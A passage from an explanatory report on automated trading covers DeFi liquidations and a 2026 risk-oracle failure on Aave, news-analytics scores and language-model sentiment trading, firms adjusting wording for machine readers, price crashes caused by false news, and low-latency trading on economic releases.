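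The prices come from a price feed, a service that copies market prices onto the blockchain. Sevim and Torres (2026) explain in *Signals and Spoils* that Aave's main supplier takes the median of prices from several independent sources. It posts an update when the price has moved by a set percentage or when a set time has passed since the last update. Such a feed measures current prices and does not forecast future ones, but it can still start a feedback loop, because liquidators may sell the collateral and lower the price that the feed reports next.

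The largest test came on 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on Chinese goods. Chaos Labs (2025), a firm that then managed risk for Aave, reported that Bitcoin fell by 12 per cent in 30 minutes. Within 24 hours, forced sales across cryptocurrency markets closed more than $19 billion of positions funded with borrowed money, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026).

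On Aave, liquidators seized about $180 million of collateral. Its founder, Stani Kulechov, called this a record and said it took an hour, without human intervention, according to The Defiant (2025). Blockworks, however, gives higher totals for the sell-offs of August 2024 ($272 million) and February 2025 ($204 million). Blockchain records identify each liquidation, so they show directly that these sales were forced. It is harder to tell how much the sales added to the fall in prices, because the tariff news had already started it.

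The follow-through rate was high but below 1, because Aave depends on outsiders who liquidate loans for profit. One borrower owed about $88,000 backed by $2 of ether, and nobody liquidated the loan. Chaos Labs estimated Aave's losses on such debts, including losses it still expected, at about $500,000.

The delay in price updates also varied. Some updates on Aave's main market arrived five blocks late, roughly a minute, and the feed for one coin was wrong by 45 per cent in the meantime. On three other networks, Sevim and Torres found that bots were forecasting the feed's next price measurement. The bots sent liquidation orders before an update arrived, in the hope that it would make a loan eligible, and these orders produced 39 per cent of successful liquidations there.

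Exchanges that offer cryptocurrency futures run similar programs, but when forced sales of losing positions do not raise enough cash, they also close profitable positions on the other side as a last step. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes the use of this procedure on 10 and 11 October as the largest so far. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that one exchange, Hyperliquid, closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way, most of them within five minutes.

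Who lost money depended on which price each platform used to value collateral. USDe, a coin meant to stay worth a dollar, fell sharply on Binance but much less elsewhere. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* says that Binance valued collateral at its own local price and therefore liquidated accounts that would have been solvent at other exchanges' prices. Aave had fixed USDe's price to that of another dollar coin, which spared its borrowers. But a fixed price moves the risk to lenders. *When the Peg Breaks* (2026) describes how traders can buy a fallen coin cheaply, borrow against its fixed price and never repay.

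### The risk feed that failed in March 2026

A risk feed sends a smart contract a judgement about what could happen, such as how fast a price could plausibly rise. Aave used one for wstETH, a token that represents ether earning interest. The token's exchange rate against stETH, a related token, rises slowly as the interest accumulates, so a sudden jump would suggest that someone was manipulating it. Aave therefore set a cap:

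highest accepted rate = reference rate + permitted growth per second × seconds since the reference date.

If the measured rate was above the cap, Aave used the cap instead. In effect, a forecast could overrule a measurement.

Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) traces the error to the first update from the company's new automated agent, on 10 March 2026. The agent tried to raise the reference rate from 1.1572 to 1.2282, the correct figure for seven days earlier. A safety rule limited increases to 3 per cent every three days, so the contract set the rate at 1.1919. The rule did not apply to the reference date, which moved as planned to seven days before the update. Seven days' growth from this low rate gave a cap of 1.1939, about 2.85 per cent below the true rate.

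Loans with a health factor just above 1 suddenly fell below it. The first liquidations came in the same block as the update, according to LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), a review by another of Aave's risk advisers. Within two minutes, 47 liquidations had covered $26.6 million of debt. Chaos Labs counted 34 affected accounts. LlamaRisk found that all the borrowers had been above the threshold before the update and put their losses at $1.03 million. People took just over four hours to correct the rate.

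The two firms disagree about the cause. Chaos Labs blamed mismatched settings and said the design was sound. In a later reply to users, it added that the reference rate had gone more than a year without an update, which made the required step unusually large. LlamaRisk replies in its *Post-Mortem* (2026) that the 3 per cent rule was public and fixed, so a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the error. It also reports that in February 2026 another Chaos Labs feed lowered an interest rate setting under stress instead of raising it.

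LlamaRisk's argument is more convincing, because the agent could have compared its cap with the current rate before sending it. Chaos Labs has since promised to add such a check.

Like the false earthquake alert that stopped Japanese trains, the faulty forecast was not self-fulfilling. The wstETH exchange rate depends on the interest that ether earns, and seizing a borrower's tokens doesn't change that rate. A cap on the token's market price could have been self-fulfilling, because liquidators selling seized tokens could have pushed the price down towards the cap.

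## How trading programs read the news

Banks' risk limits and Aave's contracts use numbers, but most company news is written in prose. A trading program can act on an article only after other software has turned it into scores. This service is called news analytics, and RavenPack is one of the main providers. *First to “Read” the News* (Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) uses RavenPack's records to measure how much the scores themselves move share prices.

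### From the newswire to the order

Suppose the Dow Jones Newswire reports that a manufacturer, advised by a bank, has bought a rival. RavenPack's software identifies the companies and, where it can, the kind of event and each company's role in it. It then gives each company a relevance score from 0 to 100. The manufacturer gets 100, because it plays an important role in an event that the software recognises, while the bank gets about 20. The software also scores the story's tone from 0 (bad for the company) to 100 (good), with 50 as neutral.

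Subscribers receive the scores about 300 milliseconds after the article appears. RavenPack advises them to use only relevance scores of 90 or more, so a typical filter would keep the manufacturer and discard the bank. Subscribers set their own trading rules. A simple rule might be to buy the manufacturer's shares if the tone is above 50 and sell them if it is below. Trading firms keep their rules and orders private, so outsiders can't measure the follow-through rate, r, directly and have to infer the response from prices and trading volumes.

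Between 2009 and 2012, share prices moved in the direction of the tone score after articles with a relevance of 90 or more, and hardly moved after less relevant ones. This doesn't show that anyone traded on the scores, because good news raises a share price whether or not a program has read it.

### Separating the score from the news

RavenPack launched its fast service in April 2009 and released improved versions in 2011 and 2012. The newer versions were better at identifying the companies in an article and judging how relevant the article was to each. RavenPack also ran every version on old articles going back to February 2004. Von Beschwitz and colleagues could therefore compare the score subscribers had received with the score from the 2012 version, which they treated as correct.

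| Group of articles | Relevance sent to subscribers | Relevance in the 2012 version |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly promoted | 90 or more | 90 or more |
| Missed | Below 90, or company not identified | 90 or more |
| Wrongly promoted | 90 or more | Below 90 |

The old and new scores conflicted for 24,963 articles, about 3 per cent of the total, according to the economists' summary, *First to ‘read’ the news* (2015).

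Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of the score only if their articles were equally important. The years before the launch provide a placebo test, because nobody could yet trade on the fast scores. In those years, articles in the two groups led to similar price changes and trading volumes within two minutes of publication.

The wrongly promoted articles had no such match. Even before the launch, articles of this kind moved prices more than other articles of low relevance did. The economists therefore compared the wrongly promoted articles with articles from before the launch that the old software would have wrongly promoted.

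### What the scores did to prices

At first, wrongly promoted articles moved prices about as much as correctly promoted ones, but their effect began to reverse after about 30 seconds, roughly the time a fast human trader needs to read an article and act. Most of the movement had disappeared after two minutes. The initial overreaction is statistically significant. The estimated reversal is about the same size but not significant, perhaps because few articles were wrongly promoted, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the average price path.

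The comparison of correctly promoted and missed articles is stronger. It covers 321,912 pairings of an article with a company from April 2009 to September 2012. For each pairing, the economists calculated

speed of response = |first return| / (|first return| + |later return|),

where the first return is the price change up to five seconds after publication, the later return is the change from then until two minutes, and the bars mean that the sign is ignored. If a share rises by 0.02 per cent in the first period and 0.08 per cent in the second, the speed is 20 per cent. Five seconds is enough for a program to trade but too short for a person to read the article first.

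The speed was 1.3 percentage points higher for correctly promoted articles than for missed ones, and the share of two-minute trading volume that fell in the first five seconds was 0.5 percentage points higher. Each difference was about a tenth of the measure's average. Neither difference was significant before the launch.

High-speed trading of all kinds was growing in those years, so simply comparing price reactions before and after the launch would have exaggerated RavenPack's influence. For correctly promoted articles, the share of the two-minute price change that came within ten seconds rose from 28.4 per cent before the launch to 35.7 per cent afterwards.

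The scores also reduced liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. Trading costs rose more in the five seconds after a correctly promoted article than after a missed one. Dealers who have not yet read the news risk selling too cheaply to a subscriber whose program has, so they offer worse prices.

These effects were small in money terms. The paper's estimates imply that a correct high score added about 0.0045 per cent to the price change in the first five seconds, or less than half a cent on a $100 share. But RavenPack was only one provider, and some trading firms write their own news-reading software, so the total effect was probably much larger.

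Subscribers relied more on scores that had recently been accurate. For each industry, the economists measured accuracy by how far prices had moved, on average, in the direction of the tone score within two minutes, using articles from the previous six months. When this measure was one standard deviation higher, the score's effect on the five-second return was 57 to 100 per cent larger, depending on how finely they divided the industries. Traders may have adjusted their programs by hand, or the programs may have learned from the data.

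A subscriber who trades on an article's tone score is using it as a forecast of the next price change. A mistaken score can look accurate over five seconds because subscribers' own trades push the price in the predicted direction, but most of that movement disappears within two minutes. A trading firm that judged the scores over five seconds rather than two minutes would partly be measuring the effect of subscribers' trades, including its own.

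The figures above come from the 2015 working paper. The published version, *First to “Read” the News* (2020), also finds faster reactions, lower liquidity and small price distortions that the market quickly corrects. It adds that the scores had the most effect on press releases, because the software was particularly good at discounting a company's positive spin. The 2018 version instead attributed this to press releases being timelier and easier for a program to interpret.

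### What language models changed

The simplest way to score tone is to count positive and negative words from a list. This fails when the meaning depends on the rest of the sentence. A headline may report higher revenue while the company cuts its forecast for profit margins, and "no further losses" is good news despite the word "losses". Language models also use the surrounding words.

Kirtac (2026), in *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading*, compared how well several models and a standard financial word list could predict from an article whether the company's shares would beat the market over three trading days. The test used 190,236 articles published after the disclosed training cut-off of LLaMA-3, the largest model. Two people sorted 1,200 of the articles by the kind of language that made them easy or hard to read. The table shows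 how often each method was right, with FinBERT as an example of a smaller model trained on financial text.

| Kind of language | LLaMA-3 | FinBERT | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly good or bad wording | 81% | 76% | 64% |
| Negation | 78% | 68% | 46% |
| Contrast ("but", "although") | 80% | 69% | 44% |
| Statements about the future | 83% | 71% | 49% |
| Meaning that depends on numbers | 77% | 70% | 52% |
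| Ambiguous events | 76% | 67% | 47% |

The larger model was also slower. LLaMA-3 took 112 milliseconds per article, FinBERT 8.5 and the word list 2.3. All three were much faster than RavenPack in 2009, which took 300 milliseconds to score and deliver an article. But if 100 articles arrived at once, LLaMA-3 would take about 11 seconds to read them on Kirtac's equipment, while FinBERT would take less than one. A trading firm may therefore prefer FinBERT when many articles arrive together, even though it is less accurate.

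The ranking of the methods is more believable than the percentages. LLaMA-3's predictions were correct about 79 per cent of the time across the whole test, which is extraordinarily high for share prices, but only 61 per cent of the time in Kirtac's own replication with public headlines and prices.

A stricter test found much less predictive power. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) gave models the news on S&P 500 companies published by 9:15 a.m., shortly before the market opened. They hid the companies' names, fixed their analysis in advance and looked at the results for January to July 2026 only once. Three commercial models' readings of the news had a correlation of 0.074 to 0.077 with the price change between the previous close and the opening. If both followed a bell curve, that would mean predicting the direction correctly about 52 per cent of the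 time. The readings had almost no correlation with the price change after the opening, which is the part someone trading at the opening price could profit from.

The researchers trained another model on earlier news and returns. It did well in the last trial period but much worse in the final test, where the correlation between its predictions and the whole day's price change fell from 0.065 to 0.020. None of the trading strategies the researchers had specified in advance made a convincing profit after costs, and no model could distinguish market overreactions from underreactions.

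Kirtac's portfolios made money after costs. They included smaller companies, whose shares are harder to trade and for which Kirtac found stronger signals, but this can hardly explain such a large gap in accuracy. If Kirtac's daily returns are measured from the previous close, as daily returns usually are, they also include overnight price changes that happened before anyone could trade at the opening.

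Another problem with such tests is that a model may have learned during training what happened to a company. Hiding the company's name offers limited protection. When Dehkordi and colleagues asked the commercial models to pick the right company from four in the same sector, the models were correct in 62 to 74 per cent of cases, against 28 per cent for a comparable baseline.

News may still affect prices slowly, even if prices reflect individual articles by the time the market opens. *ChatGPT and DeepSeek* (2025) used language models to sort news into good and bad and found that a higher share of good news predicted a higher return on the whole market in the following month. The paper attributes this to investors underreacting to good news. The share of good news explained only 1.37 per cent of the variation in monthly returns, so it would be a weak basis for an automatic trade.

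### When many programs make the same mistake

If many trading firms use the same model, one misreading can send all their orders in the same direction. The evidence that different language models would trade alike is indirect. Kirtac found that LLaMA-3 and an older model, RoBERTa, each helped predict returns when used together, so their readings overlapped only partly. The commercial models in the 2026 test had nearly identical correlations with overnight price changes, but they could have been right about different companies.

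RavenPack's wrongly promoted articles are closer to a direct test, because every subscriber received the same mistake at once. In the 2018 version of their paper, which the Federal Reserve Board published, von Beschwitz and colleagues concluded that the market is "quite resilient against disturbances from inaccurate news analytics", as quoted in CAIA's *Inaccurate News Analytics*. This was the researchers' view, not the central bank's. In their account, human traders corrected the mistake by reading the article and trading against the error. The market would be less resilient if those traders came to rely on the same software. The data also end in 2012, before language models were in use.

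### Companies that write for machines

Companies also know that programs read their reports. Luke Ellis, while he was chief executive of the hedge fund company Man Group, took coaching to avoid words and phrases that trading programs might pick up. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, looked for the same behaviour in 324,607 annual and quarterly reports that American companies filed between 2004 and 2016.

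One study of company report downloads counted a download as automatic if it came from a known web crawler or from an internet address that collected more than 50 companies' reports in a day. These downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78 per cent of the total. Companies that could expect more automatic downloads, based on the previous year, wrote reports from which a program could more easily extract tables and numbers. An increase of one standard deviation in expected automatic downloads was associated with an increase of up to 0.24 standard deviations in this measure of readability. Other downloads showed no such association.

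A clearer format helps everyone who reads reports with software, but a change of wording may only improve the score the software gives. Cao and colleagues tested whether companies were changing their wording for this purpose by comparing reports from before and after 2011, when Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a financial word list that many trading programs adopted. Before then, companies with many automatic downloads and companies with few had followed similar trends in their use of the listed negative words, relative to words on an older, general list. Afterwards, each additional standard deviation in automatic downloads was associated with an extra fall of 0.09 to 0.11 negative words per 100, from an average of 1.63. In a report of 50,000 words, that is about 50 fewer negative words out of roughly 800.

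Negative words on the older list did not decline in the same way, and by one estimate they became more common. Companies may therefore have replaced words on the new list with synonyms, which would improve a program's score without any change in the business. Better business conditions alone do not easily explain the contrast between the lists. However, the new list had circulated in draft since 2009, and human readers could have learned from it too. After Google released BERT, an early language model, in 2018, companies with more technically equipped investors similarly reduced the number of sentences that a financial version of BERT classed as negative.

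An increase of one standard deviation in a report's expected automatic downloads brought the first trade in a profitable direction forward by 13 to 22 seconds and widened the gap between buying and selling prices by 0.14 percentage points, about a fifth of the median gap. The wider gap fits the fall in liquidity that von Beschwitz and colleagues found after scored articles.

Companies avoided the listed words more if they would soon need outside finance, and less if they were at greater risk of lawsuits.

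## False and stale news that moved prices

RavenPack's wrongly promoted articles were real news that software had misrated, and they moved prices very little. False reports have moved prices much more. When a report of a bankruptcy is false, the price change is a reaction to publication alone. A real bankruptcy lowers the share price however the news gets out, so it is hard to tell how much any one report added.

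The best-known cases are famous because prices moved, so they cannot show how often false reports move prices. Some false reports have almost no effect. According to The Week, Apple's shares dipped by only 1 per cent in 2011 after a false report that its founder, Steve Jobs, had died. In February 2013, a Twitter account impersonating the investor David Einhorn had no noticeable effect on Herbalife's shares.

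### A forged press release

By 24 August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, faced a loss of more than $97,000 on shares in Emulex, a Californian technology company. He had sold 3,000 shares short at about $80 each, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less, but the price had risen above $113. That evening he emailed a forged Emulex press release to Internet Wire, a press release distributor where he had worked. The release said that regulators were investigating the company's accounts, that the chief executive had resigned and that Emulex would restate a profit as a loss.

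According to the SEC's complaint (2000), Internet Wire issued the release at 9:30 a.m. on 25 August, and a news service put the claims in a headline at 10:13. Over the next 16 minutes, traders exchanged 2.3 million shares and the price fell from $103.94 to $43. Nasdaq then halted trading because Emulex had told it the release was false. The shares closed that day at $105.75.

People carried out every documented step, and the SEC's account mentions no trading program. The release had been public for 43 minutes before the crash, and the price collapsed only after a news service repeated the claims, presumably to many more traders. Some people may have acted sooner, since the price was already about 8 per cent below the previous day's level when the headline appeared.

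### An old bankruptcy story

The Chicago Tribune reported the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company in December 2002. On Sunday 7 September 2008, the article appeared on the website of a Florida newspaper, the Sun Sentinel, with no date tying it to 2002. Google's news crawler, which scans websites for articles, found it and gave it a 2008 date, according to CJR's *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008).

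Nothing happened for about 33 hours, until a researcher at Income Securities Advisors, a financial information firm, came across the article while looking for recent bankruptcies. At 10:53 a.m. on Monday, the researcher sent a summary to subscribers' Bloomberg terminals, which many traders use to read news and prices. The article mentioned a share price of 97 cents when United was trading at about $12, so a careful reader could have spotted the mistake.

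*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs the price movements that followed. The share price began to plunge at about 10:57 and reached $3 at 11:00, 76 per cent below Friday's close. Nasdaq halted trading at about 11:07, when the price had recovered to around $8. Trading resumed at 12:30 near $11.25, after denials had circulated, and the shares closed at $10.92, down 11.2 per cent.

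Carvalho and colleagues say Bloomberg first published United's denial at 11:16, while CJR says 11:06. Even if the earlier time is correct, some of the rebound probably came before the denial, from buyers who had recognised the old story or thought the shares were too cheap.

The crawler was certainly automatic and the researcher was certainly human, but it is less clear whether people or programs did the selling. The plunge came four minutes after the summary, which is plenty of time for a person to read a headline. Carvalho and colleagues cite a study by Lei and Li, which found that traders used aggressive orders on more exchanges than usual and that trades became more frequent but not larger. These findings are consistent with automated selling but do not prove it.

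The 11.2 per cent fall is a poor measure of the lasting damage, because other things were moving airline shares that day. Carvalho and colleagues therefore estimated the price United would have had without the false report, using the equation

United's return = c + a × market return + b × airline return + d × oil return + error.

Each return is the excess over a short-term interest rate, and a, b, c and d are constants. The economists fitted the equation to prices at 15-minute intervals from March 2008 to the last trading day before the episode. They then entered the actual later returns for the market, other airlines and oil, and added up the predicted returns to get a path for United's price.

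For three trading sessions the real price stayed more than two standard errors below that path. Over the rest of the week after the false report, the gap averaged 19 per cent and at times reached 25 per cent. It shrank to an average of 1.6 per cent on 16 September, the seventh session, and remained tiny for at least another week.

The false report is the most likely cause of the gap, because the price later returned to the predicted path and stayed there. But other news about United could account for part of the gap, since the equation explains only about 40 per cent of the variation in the company's returns.

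*How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?* (2011) leaves open why United's shares took so long to recover. If traders had become reluctant to deal in the shares, the gap between buying and selling prices should have stayed wide, but it soon returned to about its usual size, and trading volume was if anything above normal. If investors had lost faith in news about United, its shares should have been unusually volatile in the following days, but they were not. Lehman Brothers was collapsing that week, but adding a measure of American banks' health to the equation barely changed the results.

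The false report also hurt airlines it did not mention. Shares in American, Continental, Delta and US Airways fell by 26 to 32 per cent at their lowest and closed 2.5 to 5.3 per cent down. They took about as long as United's to recover. Investors evidently took the report as a sign of trouble for the whole industry, although a real bankruptcy could have helped these airlines by weakening a competitor. At the lowest prices, the five companies had together lost about $3.5 billion in market value, $1.2 billion of it United's.

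### The hacked tweet of 2013

On 23 April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama had been injured. The tweet appeared at 1:07:50 p.m. (Fortune, 2013). The S&P 500 fell by about 0.9 per cent, and *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* estimates the loss at $136.5 billion. The Dow Jones index dropped 145 points and had fully recovered four minutes later, according to The Trade's *Don't make a hash of it!*.

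People in the industry immediately disagreed about whether programs or humans had sold first. The main evidence for humans is the timing. Eric Hunsader, who runs the market research firm Nanex, saw no reaction from high-frequency trading firms until 15 seconds after the tweet. A program written to trade on such news would normally react within milliseconds, but 15 seconds is long enough for a person to read one sentence and place an order. Richard Brown, who ran Thomson Reuters' automated news feeds, also thought people had started the fall and electronic trading had then accelerated it. His business sold news for programs to read, so it had an interest in that explanation.

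Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, instead blames a program that searched for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". Programmers and traders told Rogow that a small firm could have run it, since any computer science graduate could write such a program in a day. Nobody had identified the firm. Rogow also reports that other trading firms' programs read the tweet, looked for confirmation in other news sources and in market prices, found none and stopped trading. This is good evidence that programs were reading Twitter, but not that any of them sold.

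The Daily Herald reported that Joe Fox, founder of the online broker Ditto Trade, argued that the selling was too fast to have been done by humans. The article also included the argument that professional investors would have waited for Bloomberg or Thomson Reuters to confirm the story.

Fox and Hunsader could both be right, because Fox's argument is about the speed of the fall and Hunsader's is about the delay before it. Many programs trade on price movements without reading any news, and they could have turned a few human sales into a crash. Some experts quoted in the Press Herald thought that buyers only paused to read the tweet, and that programs sold in response to the shortage of buyers. Hunsader's timing doesn't rule out Rogow's small firm, because its program may have been slow or waited for other accounts to repeat the claim. Most likely, people or a single crude program made the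 first sales, and programs following prices made many of the rest.

Only trading records that identify the sellers could settle the matter. The US futures regulator examined five minutes of trading in 28 futures contracts, according to The Hill's *Markets watchdog*. But regulators had not named any firm when Rogow wrote, two weeks after the tweet.

### The tariff headline of April 2025

On 7 April 2025 share prices were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. A false headline then said that Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, had announced that Trump was considering pausing the tariffs for 90 days for every country except China. The table combines the timelines in CNN's *How Actual 'Fake News' on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025), Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* and Czopek's *Trump official didn't confirm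 a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (2025).

| New York time | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 8:30 a.m. | Asked on Fox News about a 90-day pause, Hassett says the president will decide | A person |
| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb, and trading desks reportedly circulate the headline | Unknown |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an anonymous X account with about 700 followers, posts it | Probably a person |
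| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous account with about 850,000 followers, posts it | A person |
| 10:15 | A CNBC presenter reads it out | A person |
| By 10:18 | A CNBC employee who wrongly thinks it confirmed puts it on screen | A person |
| 10:19 or 10:20 | Reuters sends it out, citing CNBC | People |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House has called it "fake news" | People |
| 12:28 p.m. | Reuters formally withdraws its alert | People |

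The S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, then lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41. These totals are rough. Moreno puts the gain at about $4 trillion in *How a game of broken telephone added then subtracted $4 trillion*.

The posts on X spread the headline but probably did not start the rally, since prices began to rise two minutes before the earliest known post. Moreno cites a report that the alert came from Benzinga, a financial news service, which had relied on misquotations on X. If so, someone must have posted a misquotation before Hammer Capital did. The original source remains unknown.

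The rally then helped spread the headline. The person behind Walter Bloomberg found nothing on the main newswires but judged the headline reliable because the market had jumped. CNBC's presenters mentioned it while trying to explain the same jump, and Reuters relied on CNBC. Each had some reason to think the news was real, but much of that reason was other people's reaction to it.

Wealth Professional, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, says the headline triggered high-frequency trading, and Moreno also mentions programs that respond to headlines. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes with trading records. People made nearly all the documented decisions to pass the headline on.

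The headline misreported what Hassett had said, but on 9 April Trump announced a 90-day delay for some tariffs on every country except China. There is no evidence that the rally influenced his decision, so the headline can't be called self-fulfilling.

### A fake photograph and a mistaken post

In May 2023 a fake, probably AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter just after the American stock market opened. The Russian state broadcaster RT and an account pretending to belong to Bloomberg News repeated the claim. The S&P 500 fell by 0.3 per cent, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market*. A Deutsche Bank strategist quoted by Fortune (2023) called the fall "a very brief selloff".

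Nir Vulkan, an economist at the University of Oxford, doubted that algorithmic trading would be the main cause of such moves. According to DW's *AI*, Vulkan reasoned that hedge funds prefer programs that hold investments for much longer than a few seconds. Such funds would have little to gain from a rumour that lasts a few minutes.

False news can also come from a genuine official account. Edison Group's *AI slop* reports that hackers took over the SEC's X account in January 2024 and announced the approval of a Bitcoin fund, which made the price of Bitcoin swing wildly. On 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright's account, which had not been hacked, announced that the Navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz, which the war had almost closed. No escort had taken place, and Wright's department blamed a wrongly captioned video, according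 to Roytburg (2026), in *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House*.

The post stayed up for about 25 minutes, as investingLive (2026) reported, and the news services repeated it. Roytburg reports that American crude oil fell by as much as 19 per cent, and that one fund tied to oil futures lost $84 million in value in ten minutes. The post accounts for only part of the 19 per cent fall, because oil was already falling when it appeared, as Bloomberg's *US Didn't Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026) notes, and Trump had said the day before that the war was nearly over.

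After Wright deleted the post, oil recovered only part of its losses. World Oil's *Oil drops 12% as uncertainty surrounds Strait of Hormuz tanker traffic* describes a market still reacting to conflicting news about the strait. Without an estimate like the one for United, it is unclear how much of the remaining fall the false post caused.

### Which prices recovered, and who lost money

| Case | Delay before the main price move | Largest move | Time to correction | Lasting effect | Proven role of machines |
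|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex, 2000: forged press release | 43 minutes | −59% | 59 minutes, when trading stopped | None visible at the close | None |
| United, 2008: re-dated article | 4 minutes after the summary | −76% | 13 or 23 minutes after the summary | About a week | A crawler re-dated the article |
| Associated Press, 2013: hacked account | Seconds | About −1% | Minutes | None visible | Fast traders joined in after 15 seconds |
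| Pentagon, 2023: fake image | Not established | −0.3% | Not established | None visible | None |
| Tariffs, 2025: false headline | Prices moved before the first known post | +$2.4 trillion | 22 minutes after the first known post | None visible | None |
| Hormuz, 2026: mistaken official post | Less than 25 minutes | Up to −19%, including earlier falls | About 25 minutes, when Wright deleted it | Unclear | None |

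Whether a price has fully recovered depends on which earlier price it is compared with. Emulex closed higher than it had been just before the headline but about 6 per cent lower than the day before, and some of that 6 per cent may have been a reaction to the forged release. United's shares didn't recover quickly even though traders could read the denials before trading resumed, so a prompt denial doesn't guarantee a quick recovery.

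A full recovery in the price also doesn't return money to people who sold at the bottom, though shareholders who didn't trade lose nothing. Someone who sold 100 Emulex shares at $43 and bought them back at the close was $6,275 worse off, and whoever bought the shares at $43 gained the same amount.

The headline figures are therefore much larger than what sellers lost. Emulex lost $2.2 billion in market value, but only 2.3 million shares traded during the crash. Even if all of them had sold at the lowest price, the sellers would have lost about $144 million compared with the closing price. Most of the $136.5 billion estimated for 2013 was likewise a brief fall in the value of shares that nobody sold.

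During the crash, Jakob closed his short position at a profit of more than $54,000, then bought 3,500 Emulex shares and sold them three days later for a further gain of more than $186,000. A court ordered him to give up about $353,000, covering gains, avoided losses and interest, and to pay a penalty of $102,642. Another judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001).

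## Trading in the milliseconds after scheduled releases

Traders sold Emulex because of a false report and United Airlines because of an old one. Either mistake is unlikely with official economic statistics, because an agency publishes them itself at a pre-announced time. Trading programs can therefore act on the figures without checking them, and they do so within milliseconds.

### A forecast inside the trading rule

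Suppose the US Bureau of Labor Statistics is due to publish the monthly change in employment at 8:30 a.m. Journalists see the figures earlier under an embargo, which forbids them to publish before the set time. At 8:30 data companies send subscribers the figure as a labelled number, so a program has no prose to interpret. The program calculates

surprise = published figure − consensus forecast

and buys or sells shares according to the sign and size of the result. The consensus forecast is usually the median of economists' predictions, as collected by a company such as Bloomberg.

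*Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (Chordia, Green and Kottimukkalur, 2016) examined 27 kinds of American economic release and found that 18 moved share prices significantly. Employment releases had the largest effect. A surprise one standard deviation higher raised share prices by an extra 0.30 per cent between five minutes before the release and five minutes after it.

The trade depends on the forecast as much as on the released figure. In the table, employment always rises by 150,000 jobs, and we assume that one standard deviation of the surprise is 60,000.

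| Consensus forecast | Surprise | Expected change in share prices | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | +30,000 | +0.15% | Buy |
| 150,000 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 180,000 | −30,000 | −0.15% | Sell |

If economists raised the consensus from 120,000 to 180,000, they would turn a purchase into a sale of the same size. The month they are forecasting is already over, so the trading cannot change how accurate their forecasts are. A single economist also has little effect on prices, because the releases averaged 20 to 90 forecasts each and one extreme forecast hardly shifts a median.

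Real trading doesn't always follow the pattern in the middle row. Rambaldi, Pennesi and Lillo (2014), in *Modeling FX market activity around macroeconomic news*, found that currency trading increased after releases even when the figure matched the analysts' forecast.

### Speed and profit

The published version of *Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* (Chordia and colleagues, 2018) covers two heavily traded instruments, an S&P 500 tracker fund and a futures contract on the index. Their prices responded to surprises within five milliseconds, and trading became more than 100 times as intense. A person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to even a simple signal, so programs must have produced the first response.

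Follow-through is harder to measure than latency. The 2016 draft classifies each trade by whether the buyer or the seller initiated it. In the first quarter of a second after the release, about 61% of trades in the fund went in the direction of the surprise, compared with half just before the release. These trades came both from programs that follow the surprise rule and from traders who had other reasons to deal, so the percentage is not an estimate of r for any one program.

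Prices can respond more reliably than individual orders because dealers' programs also read the number and change the dealers' prices without waiting for anyone to trade. The best available price for the fund changed about 500 times in that first quarter-second. A fast trader therefore finds few out-of-date prices to exploit.

To estimate profits, Chordia and colleagues added up all trades in the direction of the surprise from half a second before the official time to two seconds after it, and compared their prices with average prices up to five minutes later. Together, these traders made about $19,000 per release in the fund and $50,000 in the futures, before commissions and the cost of data. The draft's yearly profit figures fall steeply.

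| Year | Average profit per release, fund | Average profit per release, futures |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $38,000 | $165,000 (from July) |
| 2012 | $24,000 | $62,000 |
| 2013 | $5,000 | $21,000 |
| 2014 | None | $9,000 |

One supplier charged about $10,000 a month for machine-readable access to several of the releases, so by 2014 very few firms could have made money by trading on surprises in these two instruments. Competition from dealers is a likely cause of the decline, since profits were lower when dealers updated their prices more often relative to the number of trades.

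Scholtus, van Dijk and Frijns (2012), in *Speed, Algorithmic Trading, and Market Quality around Macroeconomic News Announcements*, calculated how much a trading program loses by reacting slowly. For 707 release times between January 2009 and December 2011, they imagined a trader who always knew which way the S&P 500 fund would move in the next minute, and then delayed that trader's orders.

| How often the trader picks the right direction | Total loss from a 300-millisecond delay | Total loss from a one-second delay |
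|---|---|---|
| Always | 3.08% | 7.33% |
| 80% of the time | 1.86% | 4.31% |

These losses are totals for all 707 releases. A trader with perfect foresight who invested $1 million each time would lose about $104 per release by waiting one second. For the trader who was right 80 per cent of the time, the same delay cost about an eighth of the strategy's return. Even a ten-millisecond delay made a statistically significant difference to traders who were right at least 60 per cent of the time.

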